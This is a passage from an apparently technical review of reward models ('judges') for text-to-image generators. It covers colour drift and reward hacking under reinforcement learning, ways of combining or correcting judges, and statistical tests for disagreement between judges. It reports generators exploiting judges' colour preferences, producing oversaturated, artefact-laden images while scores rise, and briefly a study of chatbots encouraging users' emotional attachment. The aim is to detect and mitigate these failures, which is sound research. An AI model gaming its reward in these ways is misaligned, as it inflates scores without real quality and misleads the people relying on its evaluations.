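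Recoloured pictures may also look unlike anything in the judge's training data, which would make their scores less reliable. If colour appears to account for only a small share of the gain, it could matter little, or the new colours could have helped while a penalty for strange-looking images cancelled the benefit. A placebo edit, such as a hue rotation of similar size, helps to tell these apart. If recolouring raises the score by 0.1 and the rotation lowers it by 0.1, the new colours may add about 0.2. But people dislike shifted hues, so part of the rotation's penalty may reflect a real loss of quality rather than a reaction to editing. Applying the colour change in quarter steps is another check, because a sudden jump in the score suggests an artefact.

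Testing many combinations creates false positives. Four judges, five colour statistics and two controls make 40 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, two should be significant by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 87%. The simplest protection is to name one judge and one control as the main test before scoring anything. For the rest, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

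### What to report

Plotting scores against colour and contrast makes it harder to present a colour shift as an improvement. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) does this for generators trained on ImageReward at three strengths. It plots scores from a held-out judge, HPSv2, against brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness, with lines marking the values for real photographs. Generators that had first been trained to match real photographs more closely reached higher HPSv2 scores at similar levels of drift. However, two sets of images can have the same average saturation and still use colour very differently.

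A minimal report on a score gain would include:

1. Colour statistics beside every score: the average and standard deviation of $L^*$, average chroma, and colour energy, for the old and new images on the same prompts. Average chroma is needed because colour energy misses a uniform tint.
2. A colour-only control, with the transform's formula, a measure of how closely the colours matched, the share of clipped pixels, and a confidence interval for the recovered share. A colour-matched control is worth adding if the new colours seem to suit the new content.
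3. A placebo edit of similar size, saved and scored in the same way.
4. A held-out set of prompts that played no part in fitting the transform, choosing the method or training the generator.

The confidence interval should come from a bootstrap over prompts that recomputes the whole ratio for each resample. If the total gain is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and the change in points is more informative.

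A few hundred held-out prompts are enough to measure a large gain. Meral and colleagues' interval implies that the PickScore gain varied by about 0.9 points from prompt to prompt, so 500 prompts would have been enough to measure the average gain of 1.56 to within about 0.08.

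## Does combining or correcting the judges stop the colour drift?

If a judge's response to colour is distorting training, a developer can add other judges or change how the score is calculated. As with the inpainting ensemble, adding judges helps if they score colour differently, but it can't remove a tendency they all share. Changing the calculation can remove a shared tendency, but it may also remove something that people like. Researchers have tried both approaches, but mostly assessed colour by looking at example images.

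### Rules for combining scores

Judges use very different scales, so some can have almost no effect on an unweighted sum of their scores. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report that scores for 50 images for one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.09 from a judge called ICT and 0.0006 from another called HP. The spread of ICT's scores would count about 150 times as much as HP's in an unweighted sum. Standardising fixes this by subtracting the judge's average for the prompt from each score and dividing the result by the judge's standard deviation.

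A developer can then average the standardised scores or use only the lowest one. Averaging ranks needs no standardising, but it treats a small loss and a large one the same. A Pareto rule accepts a change only if no judge scores the new image lower and at least one scores it higher.

Suppose an edit makes a picture more saturated and changes nothing else. Judges A and B both gave the original a standardised score of 0, and A gives the edited copy +0.5. The result then depends on B:

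| Rule | B gives −0.5 | B gives +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | +0.4 |
| Mean rank | Tie | Edited copy wins |
| Worst score | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Pareto | Rejects the edit | Accepts the edit |

Every rule rewards extra colour if both judges score it higher, but none does if they disagree. The worst-score rule is the most conservative. If A and B respond to saturation in opposite ways, the worst score drops whether saturation goes up or down, so colours stay close to the generator's average, even if that average is already garish.

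In the earlier best-of-16 example, selecting with a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.2 with saturation shifted saturation by 3.5 points. If a second judge's scores have a correlation of −0.2 with saturation, averaging the two standardised scores removes the drift entirely.

If the second judge also has a correlation of +0.2, averaging makes the drift worse. Suppose the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The average then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+0.5)/2} = 0.87$, and its correlation with saturation is

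$$\frac{0.2}{0.87} = 0.23$$

Saturation now shifts by 4.1 points. With nine such judges it would shift by 4.7, because averaging cancels the judges' individual quirks and leaves what they have in common. They also share a response to real quality, so the selected images improve faster too. In training with a fixed penalty weight, the shift would be the same as with one judge.

Averaging judges with opposite colour preferences can also cancel a useful correction. If a generator's pictures are slightly dull, people would probably like them better with more colour, but averaging removes one judge's correct push in that direction.

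### A combined reward that still oversaturates

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPSv2; Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

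Training on HPSv2 raised the scores from HPSv2 and an aesthetic predictor, but lowered the scores for getting objects and their arrangement right. The pictures had vibrant backgrounds and became unrealistic and oversaturated, and the scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, and lowered the preference and aesthetic scores.

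The combined reward gave steadier, moderate gains across the scores, but the images still looked oversaturated. The researchers say that training remained biased towards raising HPSv2. An object detector is unlikely to penalise strong colour, so it probably diluted HPSv2's colour preference rather than counteracting it. In the best-of-16 example, adding a second judge whose score didn't depend on saturation would reduce the drift from 3.5 points to 2.0.

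All four rewards also produced what the study calls structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merging into a bear's head. To test whether the judges detect these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which people had labelled one image as free of artefacts. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs. HPSv2 did so in 108, little better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Averaging the judges won't help much with these artefacts, because most of the judges can't reliably detect them.

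The researchers therefore added a judge for this fault, ArtifactReward. It uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure rewrote the question based on the model's mistakes on about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs, but this result would overstate its accuracy if any of the example images were also in the test.

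GPT-4o then rated images from the trained generators for realism and aesthetics. The table covers the small (1B) and large (7B) versions of Janus-Pro.

| Generator and reward | Realism, without and with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, without and with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| 1B, HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
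| 7B, HPSv2 and detector | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

Realism rose and aesthetics fell every time. The researchers attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. For the large generator, training on HPSv2 alone had raised the aesthetic rating by 0.10, and adding ArtifactReward removed 0.07 of that gain. If people agree with GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings, most of a real improvement was lost along with the artefacts, but if GPT-4o overrates vivid colour, little of value was lost. The study can't settle which is true because all the ratings of the trained generators came from models.

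### Pareto targets and dropping a judge

Ba and colleagues object to training towards the highest possible weighted sum of scores, because the best achievable score differs from prompt to prompt. They write the usual loss as a constant minus this sum, and argue that setting the constant too high for a prompt leads to reward hacking. But the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the problem is instead that the loss has no stopping point for any prompt.

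In the PG-OT method, the untrained generator makes 50 images for each training prompt, and four judges (CLIP, HPSv2, ICT and HP) score them. An image belongs to the Pareto front if no other image scores at least as high with every judge and higher with at least one. Training then moves the scores of newly generated images towards those on the front, using optimal transport to pair new scores with target scores so that the total squared distance between them is small.

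Taking target scores from ordinary images should limit colour drift, since the best of 50 images in the earlier example is only about 4.5 points more saturated than average. Drift could still exceed this limit, because the generator could reach the target scores with more vivid images than those used to set them.

The Pareto targets did not prevent oversaturation. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o examined sample images for signs of collapse. At step 200, it found oversaturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes, so the system removed HPSv2 from the reward and returned to step 100. At step 600, the system removed CLIP because textures had become pixelated. After step 800, training continued with ICT and HP alone, using targets from the generator's own new images.

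Removing judges reduced the share of images that all four judges rated better than the original generator's. The full method reached 17.1%, compared with 14.9% for training with only the precomputed targets and GPT-4o checks, and 7.4% with the precomputed targets alone. The best alternative method, which trained on HP alone, reached 13.7%.

GPT-4o's diagnosis depended partly on its instructions, which described how each judge typically fails and listed severe oversaturation under HPSv2. They also listed oversaturated colour transitions under HP, one of the two judges that Ba and colleagues kept, so removing HPSv2 may have reduced the drift without ending it. Ba and colleagues kept ICT and HP because they predicted people's choices best, with accuracies of about 88%, compared with 73% for HPSv2. But several of them had built ICT and HP, as well as one of the two datasets used in that comparison.

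Weighted sums did worse. When all four judges had equal weights, the sum acted mostly as an HPSv2 reward, much as in the January study. After training on it, HPSv2 scored the new image above the original generator's on 83% of prompts, while the other three judges did so on only 47% to 52%.

Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare images for prompt fidelity and visual appeal, using 300 prompts. The annotators chose PG-OT over the original generator 76% of the time, over the best-known weighted sum in the comparison 80%, and over training on HP alone 61%. All the published win rates are multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each rests on 93 comparisons. If so, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the advantage over HP alone is only just significant. The annotators didn't rate colour separately.

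Even with the full method, all four judges scored the image higher after training in 17.1% of cases and lower in 2.4%. They disagreed in the remaining cases, about 80%. A strict Pareto rule would reject all of those images, including any that people would have preferred.

### Subtracting the score under a contrasting prompt

A judge can also correct itself, in a sense, by scoring the same image twice. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) at Tencent introduced this method, called SRPO, in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They write that training on HPSv2 leads to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed areas. These are observations from training, without colour measurements. The purple cast also differs from the muted look that other researchers saw after training on PickScore.

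Shen and colleagues consider combining judges a poor remedy. One earlier approach offset HPSv2.1's oversaturation with CLIPScore, which tends to underexpose images, but they argue that this only trades one fault against the other. Their argument makes sense because underexposure affects lightness and oversaturation affects chroma, so an image can easily have both. Their evidence is a set of example images for one prompt.

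SRPO relies on the fact that judges built like CLIP compute a score as the dot product of an image vector $f$ and a text vector $C$. The judge scores the image with a desirable phrase added to the prompt, giving $C_1$, and again with an undesirable one, giving $C_2$. One pair in the paper is "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". The reward is the difference:

$$r = f^\top C_1 - f^\top C_2 = f^\top (C_1 - C_2)$$

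Subtracting one prompt's score from the other's removes any gain that is equal under both, whether or not people want it. If a more vivid copy of a picture gains 0.5 under both prompts, the gains cancel, so training no longer rewards the added colour. But a better-drawn hand that gains 0.5 under both prompts also goes unrewarded.

The phrases can also introduce their own colour preference. If the judge associates computer graphics with strong colour, the vivid copy might gain 0.4 under "Realistic photo" and 0.6 under "CG Render". The reward would then be −0.2, which would push the generator towards duller pictures.

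Shen and colleagues also suggest a version modelled on classifier-free guidance, $f^\top[(1-k)C_2 + kC_1]$. Its weights add up to 1 instead of 0, so a gain of 0.5 under both prompts stays at 0.5 and the full colour bias remains, although a larger $k$ gives more weight to the difference between the prompts.

The paper's main test fine-tuned the generator FLUX.1 [dev] with HPSv2.1 as the judge. Ten trained annotators and three experts assessed images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of images rated excellent.

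| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

DanceGRPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on the score. Direct-Align is SRPO's training procedure without the subtraction. It trains on both early and late denoising steps, but gives the late steps less weight because fine texture and colour form there. Both methods raised the HPSv2.1 score, but people rated their images slightly worse than the original ones. SRPO left the score unchanged and people rated its images far higher, so the subtraction accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

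This is the strongest human evidence for any of these corrections, but it mainly concerns realism. The training favoured realistic images and the annotators rated realism, so some of the gain was to be expected. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from colour.

A push towards realism can also override the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined 205 failures of a generator trained with a different mixture of rewards. One recurring failure was a drift to cinematic photorealism when the prompt had asked for another style. Rewarding the generator for including every requested element led to cluttered pictures, but a constraint against additions could overcorrect when applied to every prompt. The researchers therefore applied the constraint according to the intent behind each prompt. The reported win rates are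 based on Gemini's judgements, not people's.

An aesthetic predictor takes no prompt, so SRPO can't give it contrasting phrases. Shen and colleagues instead subtracted the predictor's score for a slightly noisy copy of the image from its score for the image itself. They report less reward hacking, again based on examples. This correction would cancel a colour preference only to the extent that the preference affects both scores equally, and it would also cancel credit for good colour and composition.

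### Rewarding wins instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO* keeps the judge's preferences but discards the size of its scores. The generator makes eight images for a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. Each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of wins for image } i}{7}$$

The paper argues that win rates are more spread out than raw scores, so GRPO no longer magnifies tiny differences.

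This helps if the tiny differences are random, but not if they reflect a consistent colour preference. If eight images are equally good and the judge always picks the more vivid of any two, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in order of saturation. The most vivid image gets an advantage of about 1.5 standard deviations, however slight the judge's preference was.

Training FLUX.1 [dev] on UnifiedReward made its images unnaturally dark. Adding the CLIP score to HPSv2 reduced the oversaturation that HPSv2 causes without eliminating it. The researchers saw neither fault with Pref-GRPO, which trains on win rates. However, it also used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning before choosing, so the improvement may have come from the judge instead of the win rates. Training on win rates computed from HPSv2's scores would separate the two effects.

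Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how well the images followed 600 detailed prompts. The generator got 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training with HPSv2, 61.8 with HPSv2 and CLIP, 63.6 with UnifiedReward and 69.5 with Pref-GRPO. Pref-GRPO also scored highest for image quality on UnifiedReward, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor.

Those quality scores are poor evidence about colour. All four judges also rated the HPSv2-trained images above the original generator's, even though the researchers describe them as oversaturated. PickScore, for example, rose from 22.42 to 22.62. High scores from the same judges therefore can't show that Pref-GRPO avoided oversaturation. The comparison didn't include human ratings.

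### Removing an attribute from the score

If the unwanted attribute is measurable, a developer can try to remove its influence from the score directly. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, did this for facial attractiveness. They trained a model to predict attractiveness $A$ from an image and adjusted each judge's score $S$ to

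$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the dependence and changes the scores more.

They tested the correction on five generators and four judges, fitting it on 1,000 images per generator and checking it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after. These figures come from the judges and the attractiveness predictor, so they show that the scores depend less on attractiveness, but not that people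 would find the new rankings better.

People may well find them worse, because they share the preference. In a separate study by the same researchers, 47 participants ranked faces without knowing that half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, they tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only fidelity or quality (p = 0.0018). The correction therefore makes a judge less like the people it learned from. Mannering and colleagues defend this, arguing that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it.

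That defence is weaker for colour because colour, unlike the attractiveness of the person pictured, is part of how good a picture looks. If all dependence on chroma were removed, a judge couldn't prefer a pleasantly colourful photograph to a grey one. A linear correction also can't make a score that rises steadily with chroma peak and then fall. And because the correction is fitted across different images, it could penalise garden pictures for having more flowers.

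Nobody has published a test of this method on colour. A more suitable version would use edited copies of the same images and subtract only the part of the judge's response that people's choices don't match. In the earlier invented example, the judge's response was right at 1.2 times the original chroma and far too favourable at 1.8 times, so the correction would be zero for the first edit and about −2 for the second. This version would need human choices about edits to the generator's own pictures.

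## What follows when independent judges disagree on the direction of an effect?

A change in colour can raise one judge's score and lower another's. In the inpainting study, HPSv2 and PickScore seemed to pull colours in opposite directions. APG's muted images lost on most prompts by HPSv2's scores but won about as often as they lost by the LAION predictor's. To decide whether the images improved, a developer needs to know whether the disagreement exceeds sampling error, how independent the judges are, and why they differ.

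### Is the disagreement real?

Suppose two judges score old and new images for the same 400 prompts. The developer divides each judge's average score change by the standard deviation of that judge's score changes across prompts to get a standardised effect. Judge A's effect is +0.30 and judge B's is −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. The mean is +0.05, which would be 1.4 standard errors from zero if the judges' errors were independent. Someone who reported only the mean would conclude that the change did very little, even though A's effect is six standard errors above zero and B's is four below.

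Gail and Simon published a test for this situation in 1985. They had medical trials in mind, where a treatment may help one group of patients and harm another, and they distinguished such reversals from effects that differ only in size. For each group $h$ with effect $d_h$ and standard error $s_h$, the test squares $d_h/s_h$, adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects, and takes the smaller total:

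$$Q = \min\left(\sum_{d_h > 0} \frac{d_h^2}{s_h^2},\ \sum_{d_h < 0} \frac{d_h^2}{s_h^2}\right)$$

In the example, the totals are 36 and 16, so $Q = 16$. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistical software, gives a general formula for the p-value. With two groups, the formula reduces to half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds $Q$. The 5% critical value is therefore 2.71, and a $Q$ of 16 gives a p-value of about 0.00003. Held's *gailSimon* provides a function for the programming language R that takes only the effects and their standard errors as input.

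If B's effect had been −0.05, $Q$ would be only 1. The judges would still differ clearly, by 0.35, but B's result would be compatible with no effect. The results would therefore show that the judges disagree about the effect's size, but not about its direction.

The same distinction applies to Lim and Gandelsman's comparison of HPSv3 with Gemini. If each win rate reflects 240 independent choices, $Q$ exceeds 2.71 in four of their eight cases. For the learned prompts, it is about 29 on FLUX.1 [dev] and 15 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In the other two cases it is 5 to 6. After allowing for the eight tests, only the two results for learned prompts are secure.

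Gail and Simon's groups contain different patients, so their errors are independent, but judges usually score the same images, so their errors can be correlated. If the same images happen to raise both judges' scores, the correlation is positive and the test is too conservative. If judge A's score rises exactly where judge B's falls, the correlation is negative, and the false-alarm rate can reach 10% when neither judge has a true effect.

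A paired bootstrap can test whether two judges disagree on the direction of an effect. It works like the bootstrap for dose-response curves, but resamples prompts and keeps both images and all the judges' scores for each prompt together. The judges disagree on direction if one judge's 95% interval lies entirely above zero and the other's entirely below. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% or less, even if the judges' errors are perfectly opposed. The same resamples also give an interval for the difference between the judges, which is the right measure for a disagreement about size.

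### Are the judges independent?

Two judges that agree provide less evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. If $m$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $r$, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Five judges whose errors, measured against people's ratings, have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges. The correlation is taken between errors rather than scores because good judges all respond to real quality, so their scores should be correlated anyway.

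Some of the errors that vision-language models share concern colour. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared five models' answers about photo quality with those of probes, which estimate quality from each model's internal state. In the photo database KonIQ, people's ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.60 with sharpness. All five models' answers nevertheless favoured colourful photographs more than the probes did, and gave too little weight to sharpness. The same pattern appeared in a second database. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that if five such models all give higher scores to the generator with more saturated images, their agreement may come from a shared bias. If they all scored the less colourful generator higher, their agreement would be more convincing, because it would go against that bias.

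*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five multimodal models on edited images and found that a change in luminance significantly lowered the scores four of them gave to clean edits. A made-up majority opinion in favour of the image people had rejected also reduced all five models' agreement with people, by 19 to 29 percentage points. A developer should therefore run each judge without showing it another judge's verdict.

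It helps to check whether the judges share a backbone or training data, and whether any judge resembles the reward used in training or the model that picked the images. HPSv2 and PickScore both use CLIP as their backbone, so their disagreement over colour probably comes from how each was trained afterwards.

### Possible explanations and how to test them

Several quite different causes can produce the same pair of opposite signs:

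| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The scores peak at different amounts of colour or contrast | Give both judges graded edits of the same images |
| One judge rarely uses part of its rating scale | Compare the score distributions, merge the levels it rarely uses and recompute both effects |
| The judges measure different things, such as prompt-following and beauty | Ask people about each separately |
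| The effect differs between kinds of image | Have both judges score the same images and report each kind separately |
| A judge favours the method that optimised for something similar | Compare its error rates on each method's images with people's labels, and replace the shared component |

Judges whose scores peak at different chroma levels can disagree even if both have learned that too much colour is bad. Suppose A's score peaks at a chroma factor of 1.3 and B's at 1.1, and both fall off symmetrically. Raising chroma from 1.0 to 1.3 raises A's score to its peak but lowers B's, because chroma moves from 0.1 below B's peak to 0.2 above it. Any increase from 1.0 to a factor below 1.2 would raise both scores. The dose-response curves would show where each judge's score peaks, and people's ratings of the same edits would show which judge's peak is closer to theirs.

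Judges that disagree can both be right if they measure different things. The HPSv3 and Gemini results may plausibly mean that the generator produces prettier images that follow the prompt less closely. This trade-off is real if people also prefer the new images for beauty and the old ones for prompt-following, but if they prefer the old images for both, the judge that favoured the new ones is wrong.

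### Best-of-16 against reinforcement learning

The last two explanations in the table came up in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), which compared two ways of getting an image that matches its prompt. One is to generate 16 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and keep the one that a vision-language model picks. The other is to generate a single image with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The training reward came from GenEval's detector, which finds the requested objects and then uses CLIP to name their colours.

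The study used 398 new prompts and two automatic judges. The detector judge followed GenEval's rules and used the same CLIP colour classifier as the reward, but it found objects with a different detector, OWLv2. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt. The picker, InternVL3.5-8B, came from a different model family than Qwen3-VL-8B, though its language component was also a Qwen3 model.

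Bhatnagar's main test, fixed in advance, counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it. On that test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 percentage points below one RL image (interval 5.7 to 12.8). It was 9.6 points behind under the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points ahead under the vision-language judge alone (interval −0.7 to +4.8).

People then judged one best-of-16 image and one RL image for every prompt, without knowing which was which. The table compares their verdicts on those 796 images with the judges' verdicts. The last two columns give the best-of-16 figure first, then the RL figure.

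| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | RL correct | Difference | Correct images passed | Wrong images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |
| Both must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% |

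In a second check, planned before its new images were drawn, best-of-16 was 6.5 points behind when judged by people (interval 2.0 to 11.1). The detector judge's estimate of the gap was therefore too large, and the vision-language judge failed to detect it. The two automatic judges' estimates have opposite signs in the table, but the vision-language judge's +0.5 is well within sampling error of zero (−3.3 to +4.3), so strictly speaking they disagree about the size of the gap rather than its direction.

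The last two columns explain where the errors came from. If a share $c$ of a method's images are correct, and a judge passes a fraction $t$ of the correct images and $f$ of the wrong ones, the judge's overall pass rate is

$$c\,t + (1 - c)\,f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both methods, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$\text{judge's gap} = (t - f) \times \text{people's gap}$$

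If a judge's error rates are the same for both methods, its errors shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it, provided the judge passes correct images more often than wrong ones. If the judge's gap is larger than the one people find, or has the opposite sign, and sampling error isn't the reason, its error rates must differ between the methods.

The vision-language judge passed correct images from both methods equally often, but it passed 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images and only 19% of the wrong RL images. If both figures had been 19%, its score for best-of-16 would have been about 4 points lower than its score for RL. The picker had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to contain mistakes that a vision-language model overlooks. Idefics3-8B, which is from another family, and Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times as large as the original judge,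 made the same error. Using a different family or a larger model is evidently not enough to make a judge independent of the picker.

The detector judge failed 21% of the correct best-of-16 images and 10% of the correct RL images, and its colour check caused most of that difference. The CLIP classifier it shared with the reward was an obvious possible cause, so Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a model trained elsewhere, and changed nothing else. On the 167 prompts that mentioned colours, the detector judge had passed correct RL images more often than correct best-of-16 images, by 22.8 points in the first check and 23.1 in the second. With SigLIP, these differences were 20.6 and 12.6 points.

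The shared classifier therefore explains at most part of the bias. Bhatnagar suggests that RL may have taught the generator to produce colours that this kind of check identifies easily, whichever classifier it uses, but didn't test this. The vision-language judges assess the whole image instead of naming the colour of each detected object, and they had much less trouble with these prompts. So in a study of colour, replacing a judge's backbone may not be enough, and the replacement should also measure colour differently.

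The overall gap also combined two kinds of prompt. On the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, people put RL 36.7 points ahead of best-of-16. On the other 319, they put RL 2.2 points behind, which is within sampling error. Position prompts made up about 20% of the set. If they had made up less than about 6%, best-of-16 would have been level or ahead overall on these estimates, with no change to either method.

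Better picking helped only where the generator could already produce a correct image. By the two-judge rule, one image from the untrained generator was correct for 41.2% of prompts, compared with 68.0% for one RL image and 58.8% for best-of-16. A perfect picker that knew the judges' verdicts would have needed about 7.5 images to match one RL image. When a person looked through the images instead, 3 were enough for prompts that didn't specify a position. For prompts that did, people found a correct image among 8 only 52% of the time, compared with 92% for a single RL image. A larger picker reduced the overall gap that people saw to 2.3 points, but part of that improvement may be chance.

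The evidence from people is limited. Three people labelled the images, most images had only one label, and the labels recorded whether an image matched its prompt, not how good it looked. After correction for the number of tests, the vision-language judge's difference from people in the first check stayed significant, but the detector judge's did not. The same test on FLUX.1-dev gave a gap of 8.1 points by the two-judge rule and none by the vision-language judge alone, but nobody checked those images by eye.

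In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that unequal error rates reversed a ranking. They tested whether vision-language models could tell if a picture contained the requested number of objects or parts, such as chairs or drawers. People passed the generator Qwen-Image-2512's pictures 25.4 points more often than FLUX.2-dev's. All 20 combinations of judge and instructions gave a difference 7.5 to 25.0 points smaller than that.

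People scored a third generator, Z-Image, 4.7 points above FLUX.2-dev, but the judge scored it 3.1 to 6.4 points below under all four sets of instructions. The judge's scores for Z-Image were fairly accurate, but its scores for FLUX.2-dev were 5.4 to 11.2 points too high. Because the same model was used with all four sets of instructions, their agreement is little more evidence than a single verdict. It is also uncertain whether the human ranking would hold for other prompts, and leaving out the traffic-light pictures changed both the human ranking and the judge's.

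### When a rating scale has a floor

A judge that rarely uses the bottom of its scale can shrink an effect or even reverse it. The clearest example involves text, not images. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users who are becoming emotionally attached to them. It used 800 simulated conversations with eight chatbots. In some, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed attachment to it or depended on it. In the control conversations, the user did none of these.

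Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, rated every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). For each chatbot, the researchers compared each of the three kinds of pressure with the control, making 24 comparisons. The judges disagreed on the direction of the effect in 7 comparisons and on whether it was significant in 10.

Yet the judges' overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80, normally considered good agreement. Much of this agreement came from large differences between chatbots. Within a single chatbot, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. Two image judges can likewise agree on which generators are good and still disagree about a colour change in one generator's images.

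The two judges scored very differently at the bottom of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9% and a 1 to 61.4%. Control conversations averaged 0.29 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.21 with GPT-5.2. A likely reason is a line in the instructions that assigned a 1 to ordinary sympathy for a distressed user. Singh and colleagues think GPT-5.2 applied this line to all seven behaviours they were rating, although they had meant it for only three.

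Two judges could disagree on the direction of an effect if one of them never gives a 0. In an invented example, the first judge gives 60% of control replies a 0 and the rest a 2, for an average of 0.8. It gives every reply under pressure a 1, so its average rises by 0.2. The second judge gives the same ratings, but with a 1 in place of every 0. Its control average is 1.4, so its average falls by 0.4 under pressure.

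The floor may not explain all seven opposite signs, because if pressure had simply moved every reply up the scale, the floor would have reduced the increase without reversing it. Some may be noise, since the researchers tested only for increases and couldn't confirm a decrease. Both judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest under one judge and 2.4 times under the other. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as their reliable result and the effect sizes as specific to one judge.

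A more lenient judge doesn't always change how methods rank. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) scored 3,110 generated images with a second vision-language model from another family. The second judge's average score was 1.45, compared with 1.15 for the first, and every gain was about a sixth smaller, but the methods stayed in the same order.

Image judges that give ratings can have the same problem as GPT-5.2. In the brightness experiments by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini gave animal pictures an average score of 1.02. If the scale started at 1, an edit that made those pictures worse could barely lower the score. Preference models return unbounded scores, so they have no such floor, which is one reason to compare a rating with a pairwise choice when the two conflict.

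### Showing people the pairs that divide the judges

If two judges agree on most pairs of images, people's votes on randomly chosen pairs do little to show which judge is better. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed showing people the images on which two judges differ most. Their method holds one judge's score constant while changing an image to make the other's score as high and then as low as possible. People then compare the two resulting images. If they easily see a difference in quality, the judge that gave both images the same score is wrong. The method then repeats the test with the judges' roles reversed.

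Their first example compares two models of perceived contrast for a bright square on a darker background. One model defines contrast as the difference in luminance between the square and the background, and the other divides that difference by the background's luminance. A square of 40 on a background of 20 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both have a difference of 20, so the first model rates them equal. The second model rates them 1 and 0.25. If people say the darker pair has much more contrast, the first model is wrong.

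Wang and Simoncelli then compared SSIM with mean squared error, the pixel measure behind PSNR. They added noise at ten levels to ten photographs and adjusted the noisy images to produce 200 pairs. Five people each saw every pair twice. At low noise levels, they could only guess which image in a pair was better. At medium and high levels, they could easily tell apart images with the same squared error, but images with the same SSIM were harder to tell apart, and people disagreed about which was better. SSIM was therefore the better model in this test, although this kind of test can't fully validate a model, only show that one is wrong.

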